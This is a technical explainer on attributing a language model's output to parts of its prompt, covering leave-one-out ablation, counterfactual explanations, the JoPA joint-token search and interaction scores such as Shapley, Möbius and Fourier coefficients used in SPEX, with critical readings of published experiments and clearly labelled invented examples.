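# Explaining a language model's output by the parts of the prompt that jointly caused it, and how far such explanations can be trusted

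## What it means to explain an output by its prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, which may be a single line or hundreds of pages of instructions, documents and earlier conversation, and the model writes a reply. Prompt attribution means finding out which parts of the prompt led to that reply. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, call it context attribution and say it lets people credit the sources behind an answer, remove material that didn't contribute to it, and detect some attacks that plant text in the prompt.

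Most methods remove part of the prompt and measure how the reply changes. But the parts of a prompt rarely act alone. Two passages may state the same fact, so that the reply stays the same if either one is removed, or each may contain half of the information needed for the reply. Joint attribution therefore credits an effect to a set of parts as a whole.

### How a model writes a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product with one factor per token. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, set this out with the chain rule of probability. Taking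 logarithms turns the product into a sum, where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the reply:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below) is about −2.4.

Each term depends on the prompt and on all the earlier tokens of the reply. To score an existing reply under an altered prompt, an experimenter feeds the model the altered prompt followed by the original reply and records the probabilities. The model generates no new text, so random sampling does not affect the score. One drawback is that the opening of the reply helps to predict the rest of it. Once the first sentence has mentioned a doctor, later mentions of doctors are likely whether or not the prompt still contains the word.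 The method also needs access to the probabilities, which Shilpika and colleagues note are easy to get from a model running locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

Explaining a full reply is harder than explaining a class label or a next word. A spam filter has only two possible outputs, so it is easy to see when an edit to the email changes the result. A next-word prediction comes from a single list of probabilities. A full reply is one of an enormous number of possible strings, and many others would have meant the same thing. Even a fluent reply is very improbable as an exact string. If it has forty tokens with a typical probability of 0.37 each, its log-probability is about −40, which is a probability of roughly four in a quintillion.

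Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, add that the same prompt can produce a different reply on the next run, so a changed reply does not by itself show that an edit had any effect. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) gives the main challenges of the task as textual output and input that is also text and often long.

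### Removing a part and measuring the loss

A prompt unit is a piece of the prompt that an experimenter keeps, removes or edits as a whole. It can be a token, a word, a sentence, a passage or a document. Tokens are often a poor choice. In Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for an open-source library of explanation methods, the tokenizer splits "Palm", part of a city's name, into two tokens, and a separate score for each means little. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses larger units that match how people assemble prompts, such as an instruction block, a retrieved passage, a turn of dialogue or the output of a tool.

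Ablation means removing a unit, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a placeholder or other text. Goethals and colleagues mostly use underscores, which show that something was removed. Shilpika and colleagues average over every token that could fill the position, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it there. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind all of these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that differ in one circumstance.

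A mask records the choice as a list of zeros and ones, with 1 for a kept unit and 0 for a removed one. The value function v assigns a number to each set of kept units. Usually that number is the log-probability of the original output, meaning the full text that the model wrote from the unaltered prompt. If N is the set of all units, the leave-one-out score of unit i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

A score of 2 means that removing the unit makes the original output about seven times less probable. Scoring n units takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full prompt and one with each unit removed. Liaw and colleagues consider this likely to be intractable when the units are the tokens of a long prompt.

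*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) applies this scoring to language models under the name feature ablation. Its running example is a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, which the model is to continue with his personal interests. The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as units and supplies a continuation to explain, such as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

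Captum can score each unit's effect on the whole continuation or on single tokens in it, and the results can differ a good deal. Miglani and colleagues scored the example with Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combinations of the others. "Palm Coast" received +1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores sum to −0.07, so the city has almost no effect on the three words combined, despite its strong and opposite effects on golfing and hiking.

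### Why scoring units one at a time fails

Leave-one-out scoring removes one unit of the prompt at a time and keeps all the others, so it can underrate words that suggest each other. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, give the example prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". The words that matter are "doctor" and "patient", but each scores low because the other suggests it. Without "doctor", a story about somebody's patient will very likely still include a doctor, and a story about a doctor will probably include a patient even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Chang and colleagues argue that "his" would get the highest score. Their method, JoPA, searches for a group of words whose joint removal affects the output most.

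The table illustrates the problem with two invented cases. In the redundant case, two emails in the prompt give the same delivery date, and the reply repeats it. In the synergistic case, one sentence gives a price and another gives a quantity, and the reply states the total. All entries except those in the last two rows are log-probabilities of the original output.

| | Redundant case (invented) | Synergistic case (invented) |
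|---|---|---|
| Both units in the prompt | −40 | −40 |
| Either one alone | −42 | −69 |
| Neither | −70 | −70 |
| Leave-one-out score of each unit | 2 | 29 |
| Cost of removing both | 30 | 30 |

Removing both units causes a loss of 30 in each case. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 4 for the emails, which makes them look nearly irrelevant, and to 58 for the price and the quantity, almost double the actual loss. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because their sum is too low in one case and too high in the other, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which. The scores leave out the interaction, which is the difference between a set's effect and the sum of the effects of its smaller parts.

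Captum's tutorial describes this problem using a model that predicts golf if a person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. If the prompt states both facts, ablating either one may change nothing, while ablating both may sharply reduce the probability of the prediction. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) measured how often such redundancy occurs in long illustrated documents. In about a fifth of the test questions drawn from one standard benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location that the benchmark marks as the evidence.

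They then took questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly and masked the marked location. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of them correctly, but only 53% when they masked every copy they had found. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct under the single mask but not under the full one. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is wide in all four. In each of those cases, someone who masked only the marked location would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't need the fact, when it only didn't need that copy.

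Sengupta and colleagues defend low scores for repeated material. Their measure scores a unit only for information about the output that the rest of the prompt does not supply. They argue, reasonably, that repetition should not make an instruction look more important, since an auditor might then believe that several independent sources had agreed. But they also prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, which is hard to reconcile with their own example. In it, a person asks the way to a café, hears "turn left" from two people and turns left. The researchers want most of the credit to go to the first speaker, but if the second repeats the advice exactly, both speakers score zero. A zero score here means that the unit could be removed if the rest of the prompt stayed, which is useful for trimming a prompt but does not explain well why the person turned left.

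### From scores to counterfactuals

An attribution shows which parts of the prompt mattered and how much, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the output. Counterfactual explanations come from work on automated decisions. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, credit the idea to Martens and Provost, who in 2014 explained why a program had assigned a document to a class by finding a set of words whose removal would change the class.

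Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought the approach into the debate on European data protection law. In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant earned £45,000. The applicant learns what would have to be different without learning how the system works internally. This explanation changes a value, whereas Martens and Provost deleted one, and both kinds of edit can be made to prompts.

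Fernández-Loría and colleagues set two conditions on such an explanation. Changing all the features in the set must change the decision, and changing only some of them must not. The second condition excludes features that aren't needed to change the decision. They then show that importance scores cannot replace such sets. Suppose one system approves an application if either of two features is present, another approves only if both are, and the applicant has both. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 under either system, but reversing the first system's decision requires removing both features, while removing either one reverses the second's.

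The invented cases above have the same structure. If a drop of 20 in log-probability counts as a changed output, the only minimal counterfactual set in the redundant case is the pair of emails. The synergistic case has two such sets, the price alone and the quantity alone. Shapley values do not distinguish the cases, because every unit gets 15 in both. The sets alone are not enough for every purpose either, because they leave out the size of the effect.

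A change in a system's decision is plain from its output, but someone has to choose what counts as a change in generated text, and the cut-off of 20 was arbitrary. Goethals and colleagues generate several replies per prompt, score each one for some property with a classifier, and set a threshold for the combined score. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times through GPT-2, a small early model. The replies were negative in tone on average but varied widely. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, so by that criterion "horrible" is a counterfactual explanation. Many of the new stories were still negative, though, so someone who required negative stories to be very rare would have reached a different explanation or none. The average would be the wrong measure for a prompt that yields toxic text in 3 or 4 replies out of 100.

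### Three questions to ask of any explanation

Covert and colleagues sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the measurements. A reader can ask the same three questions about any explanation of a model's output.

An explanation depends on the size of the units the method removed and on whether it removed them one at a time or in groups. If a method removes "Palm Coast" but leaves "FL", the prompt still places Dave in Florida. A low score for a single word is therefore no evidence about the effect of any group that contains it. For this reason, Captum lets users remove the city and state as one unit.

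An explanation depends on how the change in the output is measured. A fall in the log-probability of the original wording may only mean that the model would now produce the same content in different words. The choice of scale also matters. Captum's documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes* gives log-probability as the default and plain probability as an option. In the invented redundant case, removing one email lowers the log-probability by 2 out of a possible 30. The same removal lowers the plain probability by 86%, which makes the redundancy almost impossible to see on that scale.

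A score for "Palm Coast" depends on what replaces it. In Captum's tutorial, the name counts towards golf and against hiking when the alternative is Seattle, but another city could give a different result. Software often makes this choice without the user noticing. According to the *Utilities* page of its documentation, Captum by default replaces an ablated token with token 0, which is commonly the mark for an unknown word, but replaces an ablated template segment with an empty string. Two people who explain the same reply with the same library may therefore be using different comparison prompts.

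## Searching for the words whose joint removal changes the output most

Finding the words that a reply jointly depends on means comparing sets of words, and a prompt of just 100 tokens has 161,700 sets of three. Scoring each set takes one run of the model, so scoring them all at three runs a second would take 15 hours. Chang and colleagues designed JoPA to find a good set in seconds. They released it in 2024 as XPrompt and published the final version in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

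### The objective

The user chooses a number k, and JoPA searches for the k tokens whose removal makes the original output least probable. If N is the set of all tokens in the prompt and v is the log-probability of the original output, the objective is to

minimise v(N without S) over all sets S of exactly k tokens

When k = 1, the solution is the token with the highest leave-one-out score, but for larger k the best set may contain none of the top-ranked tokens. In the invented example where two emails give the same delivery date, each email had a leave-one-out score of 2, but removing both together scored 30. If ten unrelated units each scored 3, they would all rank above both emails, but a search over pairs would still find the emails.

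The search returns a set of tokens and the output's log-probability without them. It doesn't return an interaction score, so a user can't tell how much of the drop in log-probability comes from the combination. The result also doesn't show the mechanism inside the model.

One way to avoid searching through sets of tokens is to let each token be partly present, with a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can then tune all the weights at once through many small adjustments. But a real prompt either contains a token or doesn't, so the weights must be rounded to 0 or 1 at the end. Chang and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and rounding undid nearly all of the gain. The rounded masks lowered the probability of the original output hardly more than random masks did. JoPA therefore removes and restores whole tokens throughout its search.

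### How the search works

JoPA begins by computing the gradient of the log-probability. This gives one number per token, which estimates how strongly the original output depends on that token. JoPA then removes the k tokens with the largest numbers, which form the starting set.

The gradient only roughly estimates the effect of removing tokens, because it describes the effect of a very small change and removal is a large one. It also treats each token as if all the others stayed in place, which is the main weakness of leave-one-out scores.

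JoPA then tries to correct the starting set by swapping tokens. In each iteration, it randomly picks one removed token to restore and one kept token to remove, favoring kept tokens with large gradients. The model then computes the log-probability of the original output under the new mask. JoPA keeps the swap if this is lower than before and otherwise undoes it.

Take the invented prompt "Plan a beach day by the sea for toddlers", with each word as one token and k = 2. The model has replied with a schedule of paddling, sandcastles and naps. Suppose the gradients are 3 for "toddlers", 2 for "Plan", 1.5 for "beach", 1 for "sea", 0.5 for "day" and 0 for the other four words. The search might run like this:

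| Step (invented example) | Words removed | Log-probability of the original output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | none | −40 | |
| Starting set | toddlers, Plan | −47 | |
| Restore "Plan", remove "beach" | toddlers, beach | −48 | kept |
| Restore "beach", remove "day" | toddlers, day | −46 | undone |
| Restore "toddlers", remove "sea" | beach, sea | −62 | kept |

"Beach" and "sea" can stand in for each other, so neither has a large gradient. With both removed, nothing left in the prompt makes the model likely to write about sandcastles. The search found the pair because removing "beach" alone happened to lower the output's log-probability slightly, which kept "beach" in the set until the search reached "sea".

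JoPA's published formula for drawing the next token to remove has a small flaw that lets it draw a token already removed. The formula multiplies each token's gradient by its entry in the mask and applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total. Removed tokens have a 0 in the mask, so their value is 0. But e to the power 0 is 1, which gives them a nonzero chance of selection. At the start of the example, "beach" has a 30% chance, and the removed tokens "toddlers" and "Plan" have a combined 13% chance. Drawing either one wastes an iteration because it cannot produce a valid swap. Software can avoid this by setting the chance of a removed token to zero.

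### What the experiments found

Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on two chat models from 2023, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, which academics built by further training a Meta model on conversations. Both are small and old by the standards of 2026. The prompts, all under 500 words, were 108 general instructions from Alpaca, 120 technology newsletter items for the models to simplify and give a headline, and 100 mental health questions from online counselling services.

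JoPA removed three tokens from each prompt. For comparison, the researchers removed three random tokens, the three ranked highest by a baseline they label "Captum", and the three ranked highest by integrated gradients. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral stand-in for the prompt, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up each token's gradients along the way.

They measured the effect of removing the three tokens in two ways. The probability ratio compares how probable the original output is with and without the tokens, and a lower ratio means a larger effect. They also let the model write a new reply to the shortened prompt and compared it with the original. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure the overlap in wording, while SentenceBERT compares lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, so paraphrasing lowers its score less. Lower similarity means a larger effect.

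Each cell below gives the probability ratio, followed by the SentenceBERT similarity.

| Model and prompts | Random tokens | Captum | Integrated gradients | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, instructions | 0.842 / 0.825 | 0.602 / 0.680 | 0.726 / 0.725 | 0.549 / 0.642 |
| Llama-2, newsletter | 0.944 / 0.923 | 0.910 / 0.900 | 0.817 / 0.866 | 0.604 / 0.841 |
| Llama-2, counselling | 0.958 / 0.787 | 0.760 / 0.663 | 0.836 / 0.687 | 0.710 / 0.602 |
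| Vicuna, instructions | 0.891 / 0.786 | 0.654 / 0.649 | 0.835 / 0.744 | 0.589 / 0.639 |
| Vicuna, newsletter | 0.891 / 0.921 | 0.376 / 0.775 | 0.821 / 0.874 | 0.317 / 0.772 |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.972 / 0.810 | 0.811 / 0.627 | 0.941 / 0.762 | 0.783 / 0.620 |

JoPA has the best result in every row on both measures. On Vicuna, though, its similarity scores beat Captum's by only 0.010, 0.003 and 0.007. Across three random seeds on Llama-2, JoPA's similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008. The Vicuna differences are about that size, so they are weak evidence that JoPA's tokens matter more to the content of the reply. The overlap in wording is also close on the counselling prompts, with a BLEU score of 0.575 for JoPA and 0.579 for Captum.

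Chang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna is worse at guessing a missing word from the rest of the prompt, so a joint search would gain less. This is plausible, since words can only stand in for one another if the model can infer one from the other. But two models are too few to test this explanation, and the Captum baseline's results differ oddly between them. On the newsletter items, Captum does little better than random removal with Llama-2 but nearly as well as JoPA with Vicuna.

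The researchers also repeated the Llama-2 comparison on more data, using 800 instructions, 800 newsletter items and the full counselling collection. JoPA again had the lowest probability ratios. This comparison also included two methods that rank tokens by the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. Both did worse than integrated gradients. Captum is missing from these results because it ran past the time limit of at least 200 hours.

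JoPA also beat the baselines on the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, though that test used only 20 prompts. It beat them again on algebra problems whose prompts contained worked examples. The researchers also adapted ReAGent, an earlier method that explains a single predicted word, to score whole replies, and JoPA did better than it on the Alpaca instructions.

Individual examples show more directly what a joint search adds. In one prompt about a book, removing either "publish" or "publishing" left Llama-2's reply much as it was, but removing both changed it substantially. Another prompt made two unrelated requests, one for a message complaining about noise and one for some Python code, and the model answered only the first. JoPA selected words such as "complain", "noise" and "friends", all from the request the model had answered. A user could take this as a sign to split the prompt in two.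 Chang and colleagues also propose using JoPA to detect text planted in a prompt to defeat a model's safety training, and report high detection rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### What the probability ratio measures

The published ratios look too mild for what happened to the outputs. A ratio of 0.958 for random removal seems to mean that the original output lost about 4% of its probability. But the ratio is normalised for length. For a reply of m tokens, it is

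exp( [v(N without S) − v(N)] / m )

which is the average factor per token. Over a reply of 100 tokens these factors multiply, and 0.958 to the power of 100 is about 0.014. The whole output has become roughly 70 times less probable. JoPA's ratio of 0.710 on the same prompts corresponds to a factor of about 750 trillion.

Normalising is sensible, because without it long replies would dominate any average, but it makes a small ratio easy to misread. Chang and colleagues cite the 0.958 as evidence that slight random changes to a prompt do not significantly alter the output, but their own text comparisons do not support this. On the counselling prompts, the ROUGE-L score between the new replies and the originals was 0.615 after random removal and 0.403 after JoPA's removal, where identical texts would score 1. Removing three random tokens therefore changed the wording well over half as much as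 JoPA's removal did.

Some of that change may come from random sampling and not from the removal. The tables include no rerun of the unaltered prompt, so a reader cannot subtract this background variation. It would affect all the methods alike and leave their order intact, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much removing the three words changed the output.

The larger difficulty is that JoPA minimises nearly the same quantity as the probability ratio. For any one prompt and reply, the set of words whose removal gives the reply the lowest log-probability also gives the lowest ratio. Integrated gradients does not target this quantity, and the Captum baseline targets it only one token at a time. A lower ratio therefore shows that JoPA's search works, but it is weak evidence that the words it finds explain the reply better.

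Comparing the new replies with the originals is a more independent test, and JoPA's advantage can nearly vanish there. On the 800 newsletter items, JoPA's probability ratio was 0.589 and that of integrated gradients was 0.783. In a 100-token reply, this difference would make the original wording about two trillion times less probable under JoPA's removals than under those of integrated gradients. Yet the new replies overlapped with the originals almost equally, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.604 for JoPA and 0.607 for integrated gradients. The SentenceBERT scores differed somewhat more, at 0.832 and 0.849.

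*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) names paraphrase as a weakness of log-probability scoring. Paraphrase adds error to the scores when a method scores tokens individually. The problem may be worse for a search, which keeps tokens whose removal lowers the output's log-probability and so may select words that affect a reply's phrasing more than its content. A useful check would be to score several paraphrases of the original output and keep only the tokens whose removal makes all of them less probable.

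A large change in the reply can also be uninformative. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks what happens to the price of a good when demand rises. JoPA removes "supply", "price" and "demand", and the model replies that the question is not coherent. The reply changes mostly because the question no longer makes sense, which is a general problem with tests that delete words.

### How good the comparison with Captum is

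Captum is a library with several attribution methods, so a baseline called "Captum" could be any of them. Chang and colleagues describe it as masking tokens one by one, which matches the library's feature ablation. Captum's documentation also lists Shapley value sampling, LIME and Kernel SHAP for language models, all of which test tokens in combination. Shapley value sampling, as Miglani and colleagues describe it, starts from an empty baseline and adds the tokens in random order, recording the change each time. If "beach" comes before "sea" in one ordering and after it in another, each word gets credit in one of them. Beating feature ablation therefore shows the value of considering tokens jointly, but not that JoPA's search does this better than these three methods.

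The results also separate two advantages of JoPA. It measures the effect of actually removing tokens, whereas integrated gradients estimates it from gradients, and it removes several tokens at once, whereas the Captum baseline removes them one at a time. On the Llama-2 instructions, the probability ratio falls from 0.726 with integrated gradients to 0.602 with single removals and 0.549 with JoPA. Most of that improvement comes from actually removing tokens, and only the drop from 0.602 to 0.549 can come from removing them together. On the newsletter items, by contrast, single removals do worse than integrated gradients, and JoPA does far better than both.

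Speed is JoPA's clearest advantage in the published figures. It took about 15 seconds per prompt on Llama-2, while Captum took 1,170 seconds on the instructions, 1,728 on the newsletter items and 1,807 on the counselling questions. Captum was therefore about 77 to 125 times slower, although the paper also reports a factor of 1,000.

Much of this gap may come from how the software runs the model. According to Chang and colleagues, Captum appends the output's tokens to the prompt one at a time and runs the model after each. Leave-one-out scoring doesn't require this, because a single pass can score a whole text, as the energy-based surrogates paper does with its target sentences. If JoPA's 15 seconds covered 50 iterations, each pass took about 0.3 seconds. At that speed, scoring every token of a 140-token prompt would take 141 passes and around 42 seconds, so JoPA would still be faster, but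 only by a factor of about three.

JoPA runs a fixed number of iterations, so its running time also stays the same however long the prompt is. But the number of possible swaps grows with the prompt, so JoPA covers a smaller share of them in the same 15 seconds.

### How close the search comes to the best set

Chang and colleagues prove that, with enough iterations, JoPA reaches a set that no single swap can improve. There are finitely many sets, and the search never returns to an earlier one because each swap it keeps lowers the log-probability. Every possible swap also has some chance of being selected, so if an improving swap exists, the search will eventually try it. The flaw in the softmax delays the search but doesn't prevent it from reaching such a set.

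JoPA's search can stop at a set that no single swap improves, even though a better set exists. This is most likely when words are redundant. Suppose that in the beach example removing "toddlers" and "beach" had given −46 instead of −48, because "sea" made up for almost everything that "beach" contributed. The search would have undone that swap and returned to "toddlers" and "Plan", at −47. If removing "sea" with either of those words also failed to improve on −47, the search would stop there, although removing "beach" and "sea" would give −62. Reaching that pair takes two swaps, because it shares no word with the current one, and JoPA rejects the first swap because it gives a worse result.

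The better two words substitute for each other, the less removing only one changes the output, and the more likely the search is to get stuck in this way. This is a serious limitation, because JoPA is meant to find such words. A larger k makes it less severe, since a set with a spare place can keep "beach" with little loss until the search adds "sea". Running the search from several random starting sets and keeping the best result would also help.

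It is unclear how often JoPA gets stuck in practice, because the searches seem to have ended too early for the proof to apply. Confirming that no single swap improves a set of three tokens in a 100-token prompt requires testing 291 swaps. The researchers report the average log-probability over 50 iterations for JoPA and two weakened versions, one that starts from a random set and one that draws its swaps without using the gradients.

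| Iteration | JoPA | Random starting set | Swaps drawn evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −42.4 | −33.9 | −41.8 |
| 10 | −56.4 | −50.8 | −53.8 |
| 20 | −62.3 | −58.5 | −59.6 |
| 30 | −64.8 | −62.7 | −63.3 |
| 40 | −67.3 | −64.8 | −65.8 |
| 50 | −69.4 | −66.4 | −67.5 |

The swaps lower JoPA's log-probability by another 27 after the first iteration, so the tokens with the largest gradients were far from the best set. But the search was still improving when it ended, with the log-probability falling by 2.5 between iterations 30 and 40 and by 2.2 between 40 and 50. Another 50 iterations would probably have found more damaging sets and changed some of the reported words.

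The gradients save time, but the figures do not show that they lead to a better final set. Each weakened version reaches at iteration 50 roughly what JoPA reached at iteration 40. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, but scoring a swap requires only the probabilities of the original output, so someone who has only those probabilities could probably run the search without gradients and compensate with more iterations.

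The probability ratio varied by no more than 0.005 across runs with different random seeds. Repeated searches therefore find sets that do about equally well, but the sets may contain different tokens. A user reads the tokens, and would want to know whether a second run finds the same ones.

### Choosing the number of words

JoPA returns exactly k tokens for every prompt. If a reply depends on two words, a search with k = 3 adds a third that hardly matters. The same search cannot remove a fact that the prompt states in four places. The result does not show the user that k was too large or too small.

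Chang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 5 on Llama-2. The probability ratio dropped steeply up to k = 2 and more slowly after that, so they concluded that a few tokens largely determine the output. But an average curve like this can hide large differences between prompts. A prompt with one decisive word needs a different k from a prompt with five interchangeable ones, and the average doesn't show which k a particular prompt needs.

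The JoPA paper calls its sets counterfactual explanations because the original output becomes far less probable without them. This standard is looser than the two conditions of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, since JoPA has no threshold for a changed output and does not check whether removing part of the set would have been enough to change it. The "publish" and "publishing" example includes such a check, but only for one prompt.

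Checking whether a set of three tokens is minimal takes six more runs of the model, to see whether removing any one token or any pair lowers the log-probability far enough. A user who has chosen a threshold for that drop can also start with k = 1 and raise k until a set passes. If each search found the best set of its size, the first set to pass would be minimal, because any smaller set that passed would have ended the process earlier. JoPA's searches may miss the best set, so the extra runs are still worthwhile.

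### JoPA and later models

Later papers have cited JoPA more often than they have tested it. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) lists it among the cutting-edge methods for language models, but uses another, AttnLRP, to study long prompts about optimisation problems. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) compares its method with nine others on the newer Llama-3.1-70B, but not with JoPA.

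The HETA results do help to judge the methods JoPA was compared with earlier. Integrated gradients often scored low or even negative on one of the paper's measures of faithfulness, while ReAGent consistently ranked second. Beating integrated gradients is therefore a modest achievement. The comparison with ReAGent is more informative, even though it covers only the Alpaca instructions and one 7B model.

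Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), tested seven attribution methods on Llama-2-7B, using prompts for which the right explanation was known in advance. They hid an invented fact, such as the password to a made-up place, in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asked the model for it. Only the hidden fact, the question and the opening instructions can matter to the answer, so any credit given to the rest is an error. Even in the shortest contexts, more than half of the credit went to irrelevant text, much of it to punctuation and common words like "the". Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token equal credit.

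Two of the seven rely on gradients, which JoPA also uses to choose its starting set and its swaps, though JoPA itself was not among the seven. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, those gradients may mostly highlight irrelevant words, which would leave the search with little guidance toward the right ones. None of JoPA's published tests used prompts that long.

Zhang and colleagues' method also adjusts all the tokens together. It adds a tunable bias to the attention each token receives and looks for the smallest biases that make a chosen output token most probable. It uses the biases directly as scores, so it avoids the rounding step that ruined the fractional masks in the JoPA experiments. In their tests it was 10% to 30% more accurate than existing methods, but it explains one output token at a time, whereas JoPA explains a whole reply.

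To suit a joint search, their test would need a second copy of the hidden message, placed far from the first. The message now appears only once, so removing tokens one at a time is enough to find it. If there were two copies, removing either one would leave the answer in the prompt, and a correct explanation would have to name a token from each.

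## Scoring what a combination adds beyond its parts

JoPA returns a set of words without showing how much of the set's effect comes from the words acting together. Interaction scores measure this. Several definitions are in use, and they can give very different scores for the same two units.

### Three ways to score a set

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. In a prompt, a unit's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the value function, over every order in which the units could be added to an empty prompt.

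Every unit in the two invented cases gets 15 because of this averaging. Each email adds 28 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, while the price and the quantity each add 1 when first and 29 when second.

The Möbius interaction keeps the two cases apart. It adds and subtracts the values of all the subsets L of a set S, where |S| is the number of units in S:

m(S) = sum over all L within S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

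For a pair, this is v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither). The two emails score −40 + 42 + 42 − 70 = −26, so together they add 26 less than the sum of what each adds alone (28 + 28). The price and the quantity score −40 + 69 + 69 − 70 = +28. Researchers also call this an AND interaction, because it counts towards the output only when every unit in the set is present.

The Fourier coefficient of a set uses all 2ⁿ masks of a prompt with n units:

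F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) × sum over all masks of (−1)^(number of units of S that the mask keeps) × v(mask)

With only two units, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of its Möbius interaction. A single unit that makes the output more probable has a negative coefficient because of the formula's sign convention.

| | Two emails (redundant) | Price and quantity (synergistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each unit | 15 | 15 |
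| Möbius interaction of each unit | 28 | 1 |
| Möbius interaction of the pair | −26 | +28 |
| Fourier coefficient of each unit | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Fourier coefficient of the pair | −6.5 | +7 |

In longer prompts, the scores also depend on which other units are present. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method. It computes the alternating sum for S in each context, meaning each set of other units kept in the prompt, and takes a weighted average over contexts. The Möbius interaction uses only the context with no other units. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally and, for a pair, is four times the Fourier coefficient. The Shapley interaction index weights contexts by their size.

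Suppose a third email repeats the delivery date, and the original output has a log-probability of −40 if at least one email is present and −70 if none is. Without the third email, the first two have a Möbius interaction of −30. With it, their interaction is 0, because the date stays in the prompt even if both are removed. The Banzhaf index averages these two values and gives −15. Someone predicting the effect of an edit to the real prompt needs the value 0, because the rest of the prompt stays in place.

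Signs are also harder to interpret for larger sets, because a positive score indicates synergy for a pair but not necessarily for a trio. The trio of emails has a Möbius interaction of +30, although the three emails are entirely redundant. The formula assigns 30 to each email, subtracts 30 for each of the three pairs, and then adds 30 back for the trio to reach the correct total.

### Why the interactions cannot simply be listed

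A prompt of 20 units has 1,048,576 masks. At three model runs a second, computing every interaction exactly would take four days, and at 30 units it would take more than 11 years. Thies and colleagues compute exact answers by brute force only up to 25 units.

Restricting the list to small sets still leaves many to score. A prompt of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs and 166 million trios. Methods that fit a score to each of these need enough runs to tell them apart and enough memory to hold them all. In the comparisons in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), methods that list every interaction could handle sets of four only in prompts of up to 15 units, and pairs only in prompts of up to 63.

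### How SPEX finds the large interactions

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that nearly all of the Fourier coefficients are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small sets. If both assumptions hold, a method can look for the few large coefficients without examining the rest.

Kang and colleagues search for Fourier coefficients because Möbius interactions amplify noise. The Möbius interaction of five units adds and subtracts 32 values, so independent errors of size 1 in those values would produce an error of nearly 6. A Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, so such errors tend to cancel.

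SPEX first designs the masks by giving each prompt unit a random eight-digit binary code and labeling 256 masks with the 256 possible codes. A mask keeps a unit if the mask's label and the unit's code share a 1 in an odd number of positions. The model scores the original output under each mask, and a Fourier transform turns the 256 scores into 256 sums of coefficients. Each coefficient of the full prompt falls into exactly one sum. If 100 coefficients are large, about two thirds of them will share their sum only with negligible ones.

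A sum gives the size of a large coefficient but not the set it belongs to. To identify the set, SPEX runs the 256 masks again with a chosen group of units flipped, removing those that were kept and keeping those that were removed. This reverses a coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped units, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, if a sum contains only the emails' coefficient of −6.5, it changes to +6.5 when the group includes exactly one of the emails and stays at −6.5 when the group includes both or neither. Each flip therefore shows whether the set contains an odd or even number of the flipped units.

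Small coefficients in the same sum can make some of the answers wrong. SPEX therefore takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of code developed to correct errors in digital messages, and treats the unknown set as the message. With the paper's settings, the basic decoder always succeeds if the number of units in the set plus the number of wrong answers is at most five. For example, it can recover a set of three units even if two answers are wrong.

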